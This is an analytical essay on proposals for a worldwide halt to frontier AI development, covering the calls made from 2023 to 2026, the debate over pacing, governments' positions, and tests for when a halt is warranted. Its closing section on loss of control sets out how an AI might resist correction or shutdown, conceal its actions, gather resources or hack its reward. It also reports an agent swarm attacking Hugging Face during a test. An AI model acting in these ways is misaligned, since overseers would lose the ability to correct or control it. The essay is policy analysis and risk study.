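# The case for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, and which risks support it

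## What a worldwide halt would stop, and who has called for one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training their successors. A few companies do most of that work, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and several Chinese developers compete with them. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and some of the companies' own employees have argued that this work should slow down or stop in every country at once. They disagree about what should stop, for how long and why. Some fear loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can correct them or shut them down. Others point to cyberattacks, biological weapons, military rivalry, concentrated power or lost jobs. A reason to keep one model off the market in one country may not justify ending research everywhere,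 so anyone judging an argument for a halt has to know which activity would stop.

### How a frontier model is made

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, they run a very large collection of text, code and images through a neural network and adjust its internal parameters, the weights, until it predicts the material well. This takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Developers measure the size of the run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes all training after pretraining, or "post-training", as the stage "in which we steer how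 the model behaves", in a passage that Lockwood quotes. Employees then use the model inside the company before the developer releases it, either as a paid service or by publishing the weights.

AI companies' internal use of their models has become part of development. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The trend points towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable systems, which then do more of the research themselves. A law against releasing new models would not stop this work inside the companies. If the law banned large pretraining runs instead, developers could still improve existing models through reinforcement learning. To stop progress altogether, legislators would also have to restrict research into better training methods,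 which runs alongside all the stages of development.

### Halt, pause, ban, cap and pacing

A halt stops training or research that would produce more capable frontier models, but lets people keep using existing models. A pause is a halt meant to be temporary, so it needs an exit condition, a statement of what must be true before developers may resume. A ban on superintelligence forbids building AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but leaves lesser systems legal. A cap on training compute forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP, whatever the resulting model can do. Pacing slows frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work keeps up.

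Anthropic's next model shows how much these policies differ. The company has moved the start of pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027 and may delay it further. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it wants the time to protect the weights better and to improve alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions. This is pacing, and small-scale research inside the company continues during the delay. Under a halt, Anthropic would not start the run at all, and it would also have to stop any small-scale research that contributed to more capable models. Under a pause, it would start once the exit condition was met, however long that took. A compute cap would allow the run if it was small enough. A ban on superintelligence would probably not affect it unless the authorities thought this model might cross the line, and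 there is no agreed way to tell that in advance.

### The calls from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published a call signed by more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories asked AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" and governments to "institute a moratorium" if the labs refused (quoted by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The pause would have covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. None of the leading labs paused.

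In October 2025 FLI published a new statement calling for a prohibition on only superintelligence, to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bengio signed again, alongside Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that he did not see how existing research could continue in practice if developers first had to prove safety. His objection has some force, because developers learn what a model can do largely by training it, so a ban on a result tends to widen into a ban on any work that might lead to it.

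The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would cap training compute and forbid research towards superintelligence. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (February 2026), Lord Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, asked Britain to lead the search for an international agreement.

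In June 2026, Anthropic made a conditional offer to pause frontier AI development, but did not ask anyone to stop that month. Much of the public first heard of a company asking for a pause through the coverage, which mentioned fewer conditions. CNA (2026) ran the headline *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, and Fortune (2026) reported that the firm was "urging an industrywide pause". Favaro and Clark had written that if it were possible to slow the technology effectively, "that would likely be a good thing", and that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify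 that the others had stopped. The terms would have to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it promised research on the mechanisms a pause would need but still lacked.

Employees of the leading labs made a similar request on 28 July, in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. They included Amodei and Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and the rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".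 The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the request, stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare mechanisms for later and were not calling for a change of pace now.

Senator Bernie Sanders drew a stronger conclusion from the same letter and demanded an immediate pause. His post, which NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reproduces, cited the letter's warning that development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Later in September he asked Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty that would temporarily halt advanced AI and prevent superintelligence. Mint reported that he said someone racing towards a cliff does not "just ease up on the gas pedal", referring to the company leaders who by then favoured slowing down.

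*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September, is a national measure. It would pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal agency had rules and model reviews in place, ban superintelligence permanently, and commit the country to seeking agreements abroad. The bill counts a system as superintelligence if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That is a much lower bar than the one in FLI's statement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that his company's newest model, Astra, might already qualify as artificial general intelligence. An agency that took such claims at face value could ban models already in use, and the bill would have it supervise their destruction.

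More than 60 civil society organisations and experts, by the count in Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, went further still on 29 September. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) prints their statement. They want companies to cease the "development, deployment and sale" of frontier models at once and investors to pause financing. Since deployment would end too, this is more than a halt: the most capable models now in use would go as well. The moratorium would last until five conditions held:

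- independent certification of models before release, including tested means of containment and shutdown;
- disclosure of safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests;
- human rights and environmental checks, with civil and criminal liability for companies and executives;
- a prohibition on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including runaway recursive self-improvement;
- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

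| Date | Who | What would stop | Where | Risk named | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | FLI, open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All labs | An uncontrolled race | At least six months |
| October 2025 | FLI, statement | Development of superintelligence | No territory named | Disempowerment, lost liberties, extinction | Scientific consensus on safety and control; public support |
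| November 2025 | MIRI, draft agreement | Training above a compute cap; research towards superintelligence | Worldwide, led by the US and China | Extinction, misuse, instability between states | When development can proceed without these risks |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Nothing yet; asks for the option to slow or pause | Frontier labs in several countries | Loss of control through recursive self-improvement | Left to a future agreement |
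| July 2026 | Lab employees, "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet; asks for tools | International, with US support | Automated AI research that outruns control | None |
| September 2026 | Sanders, treaty proposal | Advanced AI for a time; superintelligence altogether | US and China | AI that runs without humans | None stated |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar, bill | Advanced AI for a time; superintelligence for good | United States | AI beyond human control | For the pause, a working federal regulator; for the ban, none |
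| September 2026 | More than 60 organisations and experts | Development, deployment, sale and financing of frontier AI | Worldwide | Existential threat, fraud, surveillance, weapons, lost jobs, concentrated power | The five conditions above |

### Amodei's case for pacing

The most detailed alternative to a halt comes from the head of a company that a halt would stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps:

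1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators standing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

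The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also reports the co-founder's condition that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in his sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (in which no human takes part), and pacing itself. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. Companies would assess risks when they start to train a model or use it internally, as well as when they release it. The speed limit is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build the next. For pacing, he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, though he proposes no values for the thresholds. Regulators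 could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Pacing by law therefore includes a conditional stop, because a regulator could stop a particular developer for as long as its safety work lagged. Unlike a halt, it lets developers proceed unless they are blocked.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely; if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi points out that the worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause by America or Anthropic that China does not join. He reasonably asks Amodei to state whether a pause that bound every relevant party would be desirable.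 A worldwide halt would bind China by definition, so the worry about authoritarian states would apply only if the halt might not be enforced. The rest of Amodei's case against it would rest on the benefits of AI and his confidence in safe development. Hunt recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, by contrast, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit.

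### How the reasons have changed

In 2023 the signatories argued mostly from where they thought the race was heading. Longterm Wiki summarises their case as a warning about a dangerous and uncontrolled race, with a call for shared safety protocols, independent audits and faster work on governance. By 2026 advocates could point to events. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI's growing ability to build its successors has drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July. FLI's requests also changed, from a threshold set by one model in 2023 to a ban on a particular result in 2025. In September 2026 its president, Aguirre (2026), asked for licensing, liability and a halt to "the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement" in *World leaders at the UN call to rein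 in superintelligence race*. The civil society groups instead rest much of their case on harms they say they have already documented, and mention the existential threat as something experts warn of.

Amodei also maintains that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that an extra year or two, if researchers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger.

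The claim is plausible for research that depends on watching models misbehave. It does not refute the 2023 letter, whose signatories also wanted time for audits and governance, which governments could have begun with weaker models or none. It also does not favour pacing over a halt. Existing models would stay in use under a halt, and researchers could go on studying them. They would lose the chance to study the next generation, and how much that matters depends on how soon they would run out of things to learn from today's models.

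### Where governments stand

The two governments whose consent a worldwide halt would need most have not embraced one. At the UN General Assembly in September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre records, and he has resisted calls for greater oversight at home. His administration has nonetheless held back models around the time of their release. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Those measures restricted access to finished models but did not stop the training of new ones.

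On 20 September, senior American and Chinese officials pledged further discussions on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Xi's visit to Washington later that week produced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure obliges either country to train fewer or smaller models. At the end of November, Amodei was still listing coordination with China as something for Washington to pursue.

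Other governments want to control frontier AI more than to delay it. On 21 September, twenty-two leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission, endorsed a declaration initiated by Finland and Norway. They asked for common standards and mandatory testing before deployment, and for UN member states to explore an institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among those who endorsed it. The declaration contains no outright request for a slowdown. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, came closer the next day when he called for "responsible pacing".

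The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass Congress when its sponsors unveiled it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A central argument against sweeping restrictions was that China would carry on while America slowed. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Republicans controlled Congress when the bill was unveiled but will lose it to the Democrats in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

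## How to tell whether a risk calls for a worldwide halt or a national one

The Sanders–Casar bill would stop frontier development in the United States, while the civil society groups want to stop it everywhere, citing some of the same dangers. A worldwide halt is much harder to obtain than a national law because rival governments must agree to it and there must be some way to check on them. Anyone who asks for a worldwide halt should therefore be able to explain why national law would fail. Five tests help judge that explanation.

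| Test | Question | Answer that favours a worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Does the harm cross borders? | Yes, and other countries cannot keep it out |
| Remaining developers | Does the danger persist if one country stops? | Yes |
| Stage | Does the danger arise in training and internal use, or only on release? | In training or internal use |
| Narrower remedies | Would access limits, safeguards or better defences do as well? | No |
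| Use of time | Would the time gained lower the risk? | Yes |

This set of tests is a new synthesis and is not established in the literature. It draws on research into AI governance, economic work on why countries fail to supply things that would benefit them all, and philosophical work on how a civilisation should handle inventions that could destroy it. The tests of spread and remaining developers show whether countries have to act together. The tests of stage, narrower remedies and use of time show whether their joint action has to be a halt. Many problems need worldwide cooperation but not a halt. Aviation, for example, needs pilots and air traffic controllers to follow common language rules, but it doesn't need flights to stop.

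### Spread

A worldwide measure is warranted only when the harm could reach almost anyone. When SARS broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, so other countries could not prepare. Within weeks it had spread around the world, as the economist Scott Barrett recounts in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). China had broken no rule, because the international health regulations of the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Pollution in the Great Lakes also crosses a border, but the United States and Canada can settle that between themselves.

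In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) give four reasons for governing AI internationally. The first is harm of this kind, which they call a cross-border externality, a cost that falls on people outside the country responsible. The second is regulatory arbitrage, where companies move their work to wherever the rules are weakest. The third is uneven governance capacity, where some states lack the means to supervise AI properly. The fourth is interoperability, the need for different countries' systems and rules to work together.

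Dennis and colleagues applied these factors to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from international action on content provenance, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols and the oversight of computing providers. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. None of the nine areas concerns a halt, so the framework can help decide which rules countries should share, but it doesn't settle whether any of those rules should forbid development.

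AI risks pass the spread test fairly easily. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that people anywhere can use many models online, that someone could release an AI-designed pathogen far from where they designed it, and that AI-written propaganda can target any country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that cross-border harm is built into AI supply chains. If that is right, nearly every AI risk crosses borders, and the test separates them only if we also ask whether the receiving country can protect itself. A government can forbid domestic employers to use a foreign hiring system, but it has no comparable way to keep out a pandemic.

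*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a similarly named measure, "reach", for a different purpose. It classifies risks by whether the harm stays mostly with those directly involved in the activity or spills over to others. Chin puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the contained group, although a contagious pathogen would spread across borders.

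### Remaining developers

National restraint can remove a danger, reduce it or leave it untouched, depending on how each country's effort adds up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules. If members of a community contribute amounts x₁, x₂ and so on to a public good, the amount that everyone enjoys may be:

- the sum of all contributions (summation, or aggregate effort);
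- the largest contribution (best shot, or single best effort);
- the smallest contribution (weakest link).

Climate change follows the summation rule, because it depends on total emissions. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, in Resources, explains that one capable country could deflect an asteroid headed for Earth on everybody's behalf. Smallpox was a weakest-link problem. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate their contacts, the disease would still exist, whatever other countries had done. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, meaning agreements among states about what they ought not to do. A worldwide halt is an agreement of that kind, and the weakest-link rule explains why it might have to include everyone.

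Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe over some period. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If three developers stop, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. That removes more than half of the risk, so this case is milder than Hirshleifer's strict rule, under which safety would depend entirely on the least careful developer. But the three that stopped can do nothing more to reduce the nearly one-in-ten chance that remains.

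The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Risk if all five continue | Risk after three stop |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 5% each | 22.6% | 9.75% |
| One shared flaw, 5% likely, that makes every developer's model catastrophic | 5% | 5% |
| Three careful developers (2% each) and two careless ones (10% each); the careful ones stop | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| 5% each, but the two who remain start to rush (12% each) | 22.6% | 22.6% |
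| 5% each, but the two who remain take more care (2% each) | 22.6% | 4.0% |

The argument depends most on whether the developers' risks are correlated. Frontier developers train similar networks by similar methods, so a flaw in the common method might appear in all their models. If five developers share such a flaw, the total risk is lower than if their risks were independent, but stopping only some of them doesn't reduce it, because one developer who continues poses as much risk as all five.

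Who stops matters almost as much. The developers who worry about catastrophe are presumably the most likely to stop voluntarily, and they are also the most likely to have been careful. In the third row, their departure lowers the risk by less than five percentage points. If the two careless developers had stopped instead, the risk would have fallen to 5.9%. The benefit of a partial halt is also easy to cancel. In the fourth row, the two remaining developers cut enough corners to raise their individual risks from 5% to 12%, and the total risk returns to its original level.

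Well-meaning developers can produce the same outcome. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of agents who all want the common good and can each start something that would affect everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the group goes ahead more often than it should, because the decision falls to whoever most underestimates the harm. If an experiment is too dangerous to run, and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one will run it is 41%.

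*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, stresses the paper's concession that the historical record does not support a general principle of deferring to the group. That is a good reason not to treat every lone dissenter as reckless, but it matters less where a single mistake would be irreversible and affect everyone, because the record contains no such case to learn from.

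National rules can also change who the remaining developers are. In the model in *AI regulation*, a government regulates conduct it considers harmful to its citizens, companies comply or look for a way around the rules, and the government then tolerates the evasion or extends its rules across borders. A national halt would give companies a much stronger reason to leave than an ordinary safety rule does, because complying would end their frontier work.

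### Stage

A technology can do damage by accident while its makers are still finding out how it works. Nick Bostrom illustrates this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) with a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested in the Pacific in 1954. The scientists expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A treaty against using such bombs in war would not have prevented the accident. By contrast, the chemicals that thin the ozone layer do harm when they escape into the atmosphere in quantity, so governments could restrict their production and use while still letting chemists study them.

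Which activity the law has to restrict depends on when the danger from AI arises. Large-scale fraud requires a model that many people can use, so a regulator could address it at release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule about public release would have applied too late to prevent it. Chin cites an earlier scheme that similarly sorts the routes to dangerous AI by whether they begin before or after deployment.

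If someone steals the weights of an unreleased model, the public faces many of the dangers of a release, even though the developer never chose to release it. Trager and colleagues expect that outsiders may copy proprietary systems against their creators' wishes. The stage test gives a less clear answer for these risks, because better security might address them while training continues.

### Narrower remedies

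Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping physics because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials are difficult and expensive to make, so governments could control them. Bostrom counted only nine nuclear states more than seventy years after Hiroshima, and he gives treaties and anti-proliferation efforts part of the credit. He then imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make a bomb. Controls on materials would then have been hopeless, because the ingredients were everywhere.

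Bostrom uses the example to introduce a wider hypothesis. If technology keeps advancing, he suggests, it may at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition states cannot reliably stop every dangerous individual, no institution can reliably make states cooperate where vital interests are at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

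- Type-1: a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few malicious people can bring about the devastation.
- Type-2a: powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so, for example because whoever strikes first wins.
- Type-2b: a great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and together they do enough to devastate civilisation. His example is a much worse version of global warming.
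- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated actors go ahead because they wrongly expect the benefits to exceed the costs.

Against Type-1 dangers, governments can restrict access to scarce equipment, screen the people who use it and police their own territory. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that individuals would not own the machines that make it. Each state would still depend on other states to police their own territory. Type-2 dangers call for agreement between states, because even perfect policing at home fails when governments themselves, or the many people whose conduct they permit, have reasons to continue the dangerous activity.

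One of Bostrom's variations resembles the argument about AI. In it, the Manhattan Project's physicists calculate a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they need another ten years to find out whether it would. They would want all of humanity to wait, but they might test the bomb anyway for fear that Germany would build one first. Bostrom classifies this as Type-2a because the actors can see the danger and competition drives them on. If AI developers are in that position, a worldwide halt fits the problem better than it would fit misuse by scattered individuals.

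Even so, he calls giving up technological development as a whole "exceedingly unpromising", and thinks that a complete stop would itself be a catastrophe. He does think it sensible to forgo unusually dangerous lines of work, such as laser isotope separation, which could make bomb material easier to produce. An argument for halting frontier AI therefore has to show that frontier AI is more like laser isotope separation than like physics. That is hard to show because the technology is so broad that the same general-purpose model may help both a chemist and a poisoner.

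Other international remedies stop short of a halt. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's regulation meets minimum standards. Member states would refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. This would deal with regulatory arbitrage and uneven capacity, since a company would gain little by moving to a country whose products member states wouldn't import. But the scheme covers only civilian AI, and a state that wanted a powerful model for its own army would be less deterred by losing customers.

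### Use of time

In 1942, Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer ordered further calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed this three years later. Taking time to check was useful because the physicists had a definite question, a method for answering it, and a possible result that could have persuaded them to stop.

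Delay can also help when nobody yet has a complete solution. Bostrom argues that protective technologies should arrive before dangerous ones, and that even if every harmful invention will come eventually, it can help "to buy a little time". A dangerous laboratory technique may at first require rare equipment and skill, so screening staff carefully for a few years could give governments time to prepare before the technique becomes easy. He adds that where protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, a delay only postpones the trouble.

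Anyone who proposes a halt should therefore be able to name the work to be done during it. Amodei criticised the 2023 letter on the grounds that researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the models of the day. If the concern is unemployment, the work might be a new system of income support, which legislators could pass or fail to pass however fast AI progresses. The length of the halt also matters, because a research programme that needs five years gains little from a six-month delay. How long a country can delay alone depends on how far ahead it is.

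### The arithmetic of a lead

If the leading country halts alone and the next country keeps its previous speed, the halt can delay the world frontier by no more than the gap between them. If that gap is L months, the world's most capable model stays at the same level for L months, until the follower catches up and moves on. Each later advance then arrives L months later than it otherwise would have. If the leader resumes after H months, the delay is the smaller of H and L.

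Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are around 7 months ahead of China's, a figure taken from a 2026 estimate by Emberson. With L at 7 months, the effect of an American halt would be:

| Length of American halt | Delay to the world frontier | United States when it resumes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months ahead |
| 7 months | 7 months | Level |
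| 12 months | 7 months | 5 months behind |
| 5 years | 7 months | 53 months behind |

A halt by a single American company would cause a shorter delay than this if another American company was close behind, because the delay depends on how far behind the nearest rival in any country is.

The weak point is the assumption that the follower keeps its speed, which affects the delay more than the size of the lead does. If the lead is L months and the follower's speed after the halt is s times its speed before, an advance that would have come T months after the halt began now takes (L + T)/s months. With a lead of 7 months, an advance that was one year away takes 19 months if the follower's speed is unchanged, a delay of 7 months. If the follower slows to half its speed, the advance takes 38 months, a delay of 26. If the follower speeds up by half, the delay is less than one month, and an advance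 that was two years away arrives about three months earlier than if nobody had stopped.

There are good reasons to expect a follower to slow down if the leader halts. A follower saves effort by studying the leader's published methods and by training its own model on the answers of a better one. After a halt, the leader's existing models would stay in use and the follower could keep training on their answers for a while, but the leader would produce no better model to imitate. The follower may also rely on the leader's chips. Trager and colleagues describe the supply chains for specialised AI chips as highly concentrated, which would let a few countries slow the others by refusing to sell.

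China also has much less computing capacity than the United States. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, puts the American share of the world's AI computing at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. He gives no source for these figures in his September 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal*, so they are a rough guide at best. China might still be able to gather enough chips for one very large training run, but it would have fewer left for the experiments that make the next run better.

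The Soviet atomic bomb gives some idea of how much time a country can save by copying the leader. It came four years after the American one, with help from spies in the Manhattan Project. Bostrom reports that without espionage the Soviet Union would still have built the bomb, but a year or two later.

Other effects would shorten the delay. Barrett explains that when only some countries cut pollution, their industries' costs rise and polluting production moves to the countries that did not. Researchers and investors might leave a country that had halted AI in the same way. A rival government that saw a chance to take first place might spend far more, and if its spies stole the leader's best model, the lead would disappear at once. New competitors could also appear quickly. Finke notes that the fastest completed frontier data centre took around four months to build, and that the fastest planned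 gigawatt-scale one is expected to take 12 months.

### The case for stopping alone

A leading country can halt briefly and stay ahead. If the United States leads China by 7 months, it would still be ahead after a 3-month halt, even if China didn't slow down. During those months, American officials could invite China to join, and American researchers could work on problems they had put off. If the most dangerous capabilities lie just beyond the best existing model, the halt would also postpone the danger everywhere, because nobody else would be close enough to reach them in that time.

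A country that halts first might influence what others do. Barrett observes that a country's decision to join a treaty is rarely independent of other countries' decisions. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, Australia stayed out too, and Canada, whose largest trading partner was now outside the agreement, ratified only after some hesitation. If the leading AI power halted first, the same effect could encourage others to join. A government is unlikely to persuade its rivals to stop while its own companies race ahead. Stopping those companies would be a visible sacrifice, which is better evidence of sincerity than a speech.

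Whether the rival would follow depends on what its leaders believe. Barrett distinguishes two situations that can arise when every country but one has eliminated a disease. If the last country would gain by eliminating it too, the world has a coordination problem, and confidence that the others will do their part may be enough. If the last country would rather save the money, the world has a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does better by defecting whatever the others do, so an agreement needs enforcement. Similarly, a Chinese government convinced that the next generation of models could escape everyone's control would have its own reasons to stop once the Americans had, while one that thought the risk small and the benefits enormous would continue and take the lead.

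Hirshleifer's results explain why both outcomes are plausible. He found that people neglect a public good much less under the weakest-link rule than under the summation rule, because each person has a veto over the result. He used this to explain the unselfishness people often show in disasters. The neglect is worse under the best-shot rule, which tends to apply where there is a single overwhelming prize. A race to superintelligence may combine a weakest-link danger with a prize that each competitor hopes to keep for itself. One country's restraint will do less to persuade the others to hold back the more they think about that prize.

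The strongest objection to an open-ended national halt is that the country loses bargaining power as the halt goes on. In the first month, the United States can threaten to resume and stay ahead. After seven months it can only threaten to resume and compete, and after a year it would be trying to catch up. A rival that expects the halt to continue does best by waiting. Bostrom is more generally sceptical, arguing that one actor's decision to be more cautious "may not help much" against a Type-2a danger and would do almost nothing against Type-1 and Type-2b dangers. Opponents also fear that an authoritarian state would build the most powerful systems first.

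A conditional halt avoids much of this. Barrett describes how two countries that share a polluted lake can agree that neither has to act until both have ratified, and that each will comply only while the other does. Anthropic's offer to pause if other frontier developers verifiably do the same follows that pattern. Where the conditions are not yet in place, the leading country could still stop for less time than its lead, announce when it will resume, and extend the halt only if its rivals join. This would risk a few months of progress for a chance at an agreement. An indefinite halt by one country might delay worldwide development for longer if its followers depend heavily on it, but the country would risk its whole lead if they don't.

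## Loss of control over advanced AI

Who builds the system matters less for loss of control than for any other AI risk. If nobody can correct or shut down an AI far more capable than people, neither its developer's good intentions nor national borders will protect anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI state that conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, makes much the same case to legislators.

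The argument has five steps, and people who accept the early ones often reject the later ones:

1. Developers train systems that they cannot fully inspect. Few people in the field dispute this.
2. The goals a system acquires in training may differ from the ones its developers intended. Most researchers accept the possibility. They dispute how large the difference would be and whether developers could find and correct it.
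3. A system far more capable than people could resist correction. This is disputed.
4. The result could be human extinction. This is the most disputed step.
5. It therefore does not matter who builds the system. This follows only if the first four steps hold for careful developers as well as careless ones, which Amodei denies.

### From training to extinction

Engineers can read every weight in a neural network, but they cannot tell from the weights what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried. Developers therefore judge a model mostly by watching what it does. OpenAI concedes in *People must remain in control of the future* that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

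The second step concerns what training rewards. When a model learns to repair programs, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever passes the grader's tests, which is usually a real repair but occasionally a trick, known as reward hacking. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception. The comparison shows that a selection process can produce goals quite unlike its criterion. It is weaker as a forecast, because developers, unlike natural selection, can examine the results partway through and change course.

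The third step does not require an AI to have anything like a survival instinct, because a system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches the system off or changes the goal. A sufficiently capable planner would therefore have a reason to avoid correction, gather resources and conceal what it was doing. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The step assumes that the system holds a goal steadily over a long period and is capable enough to succeed against people trying to stop it.

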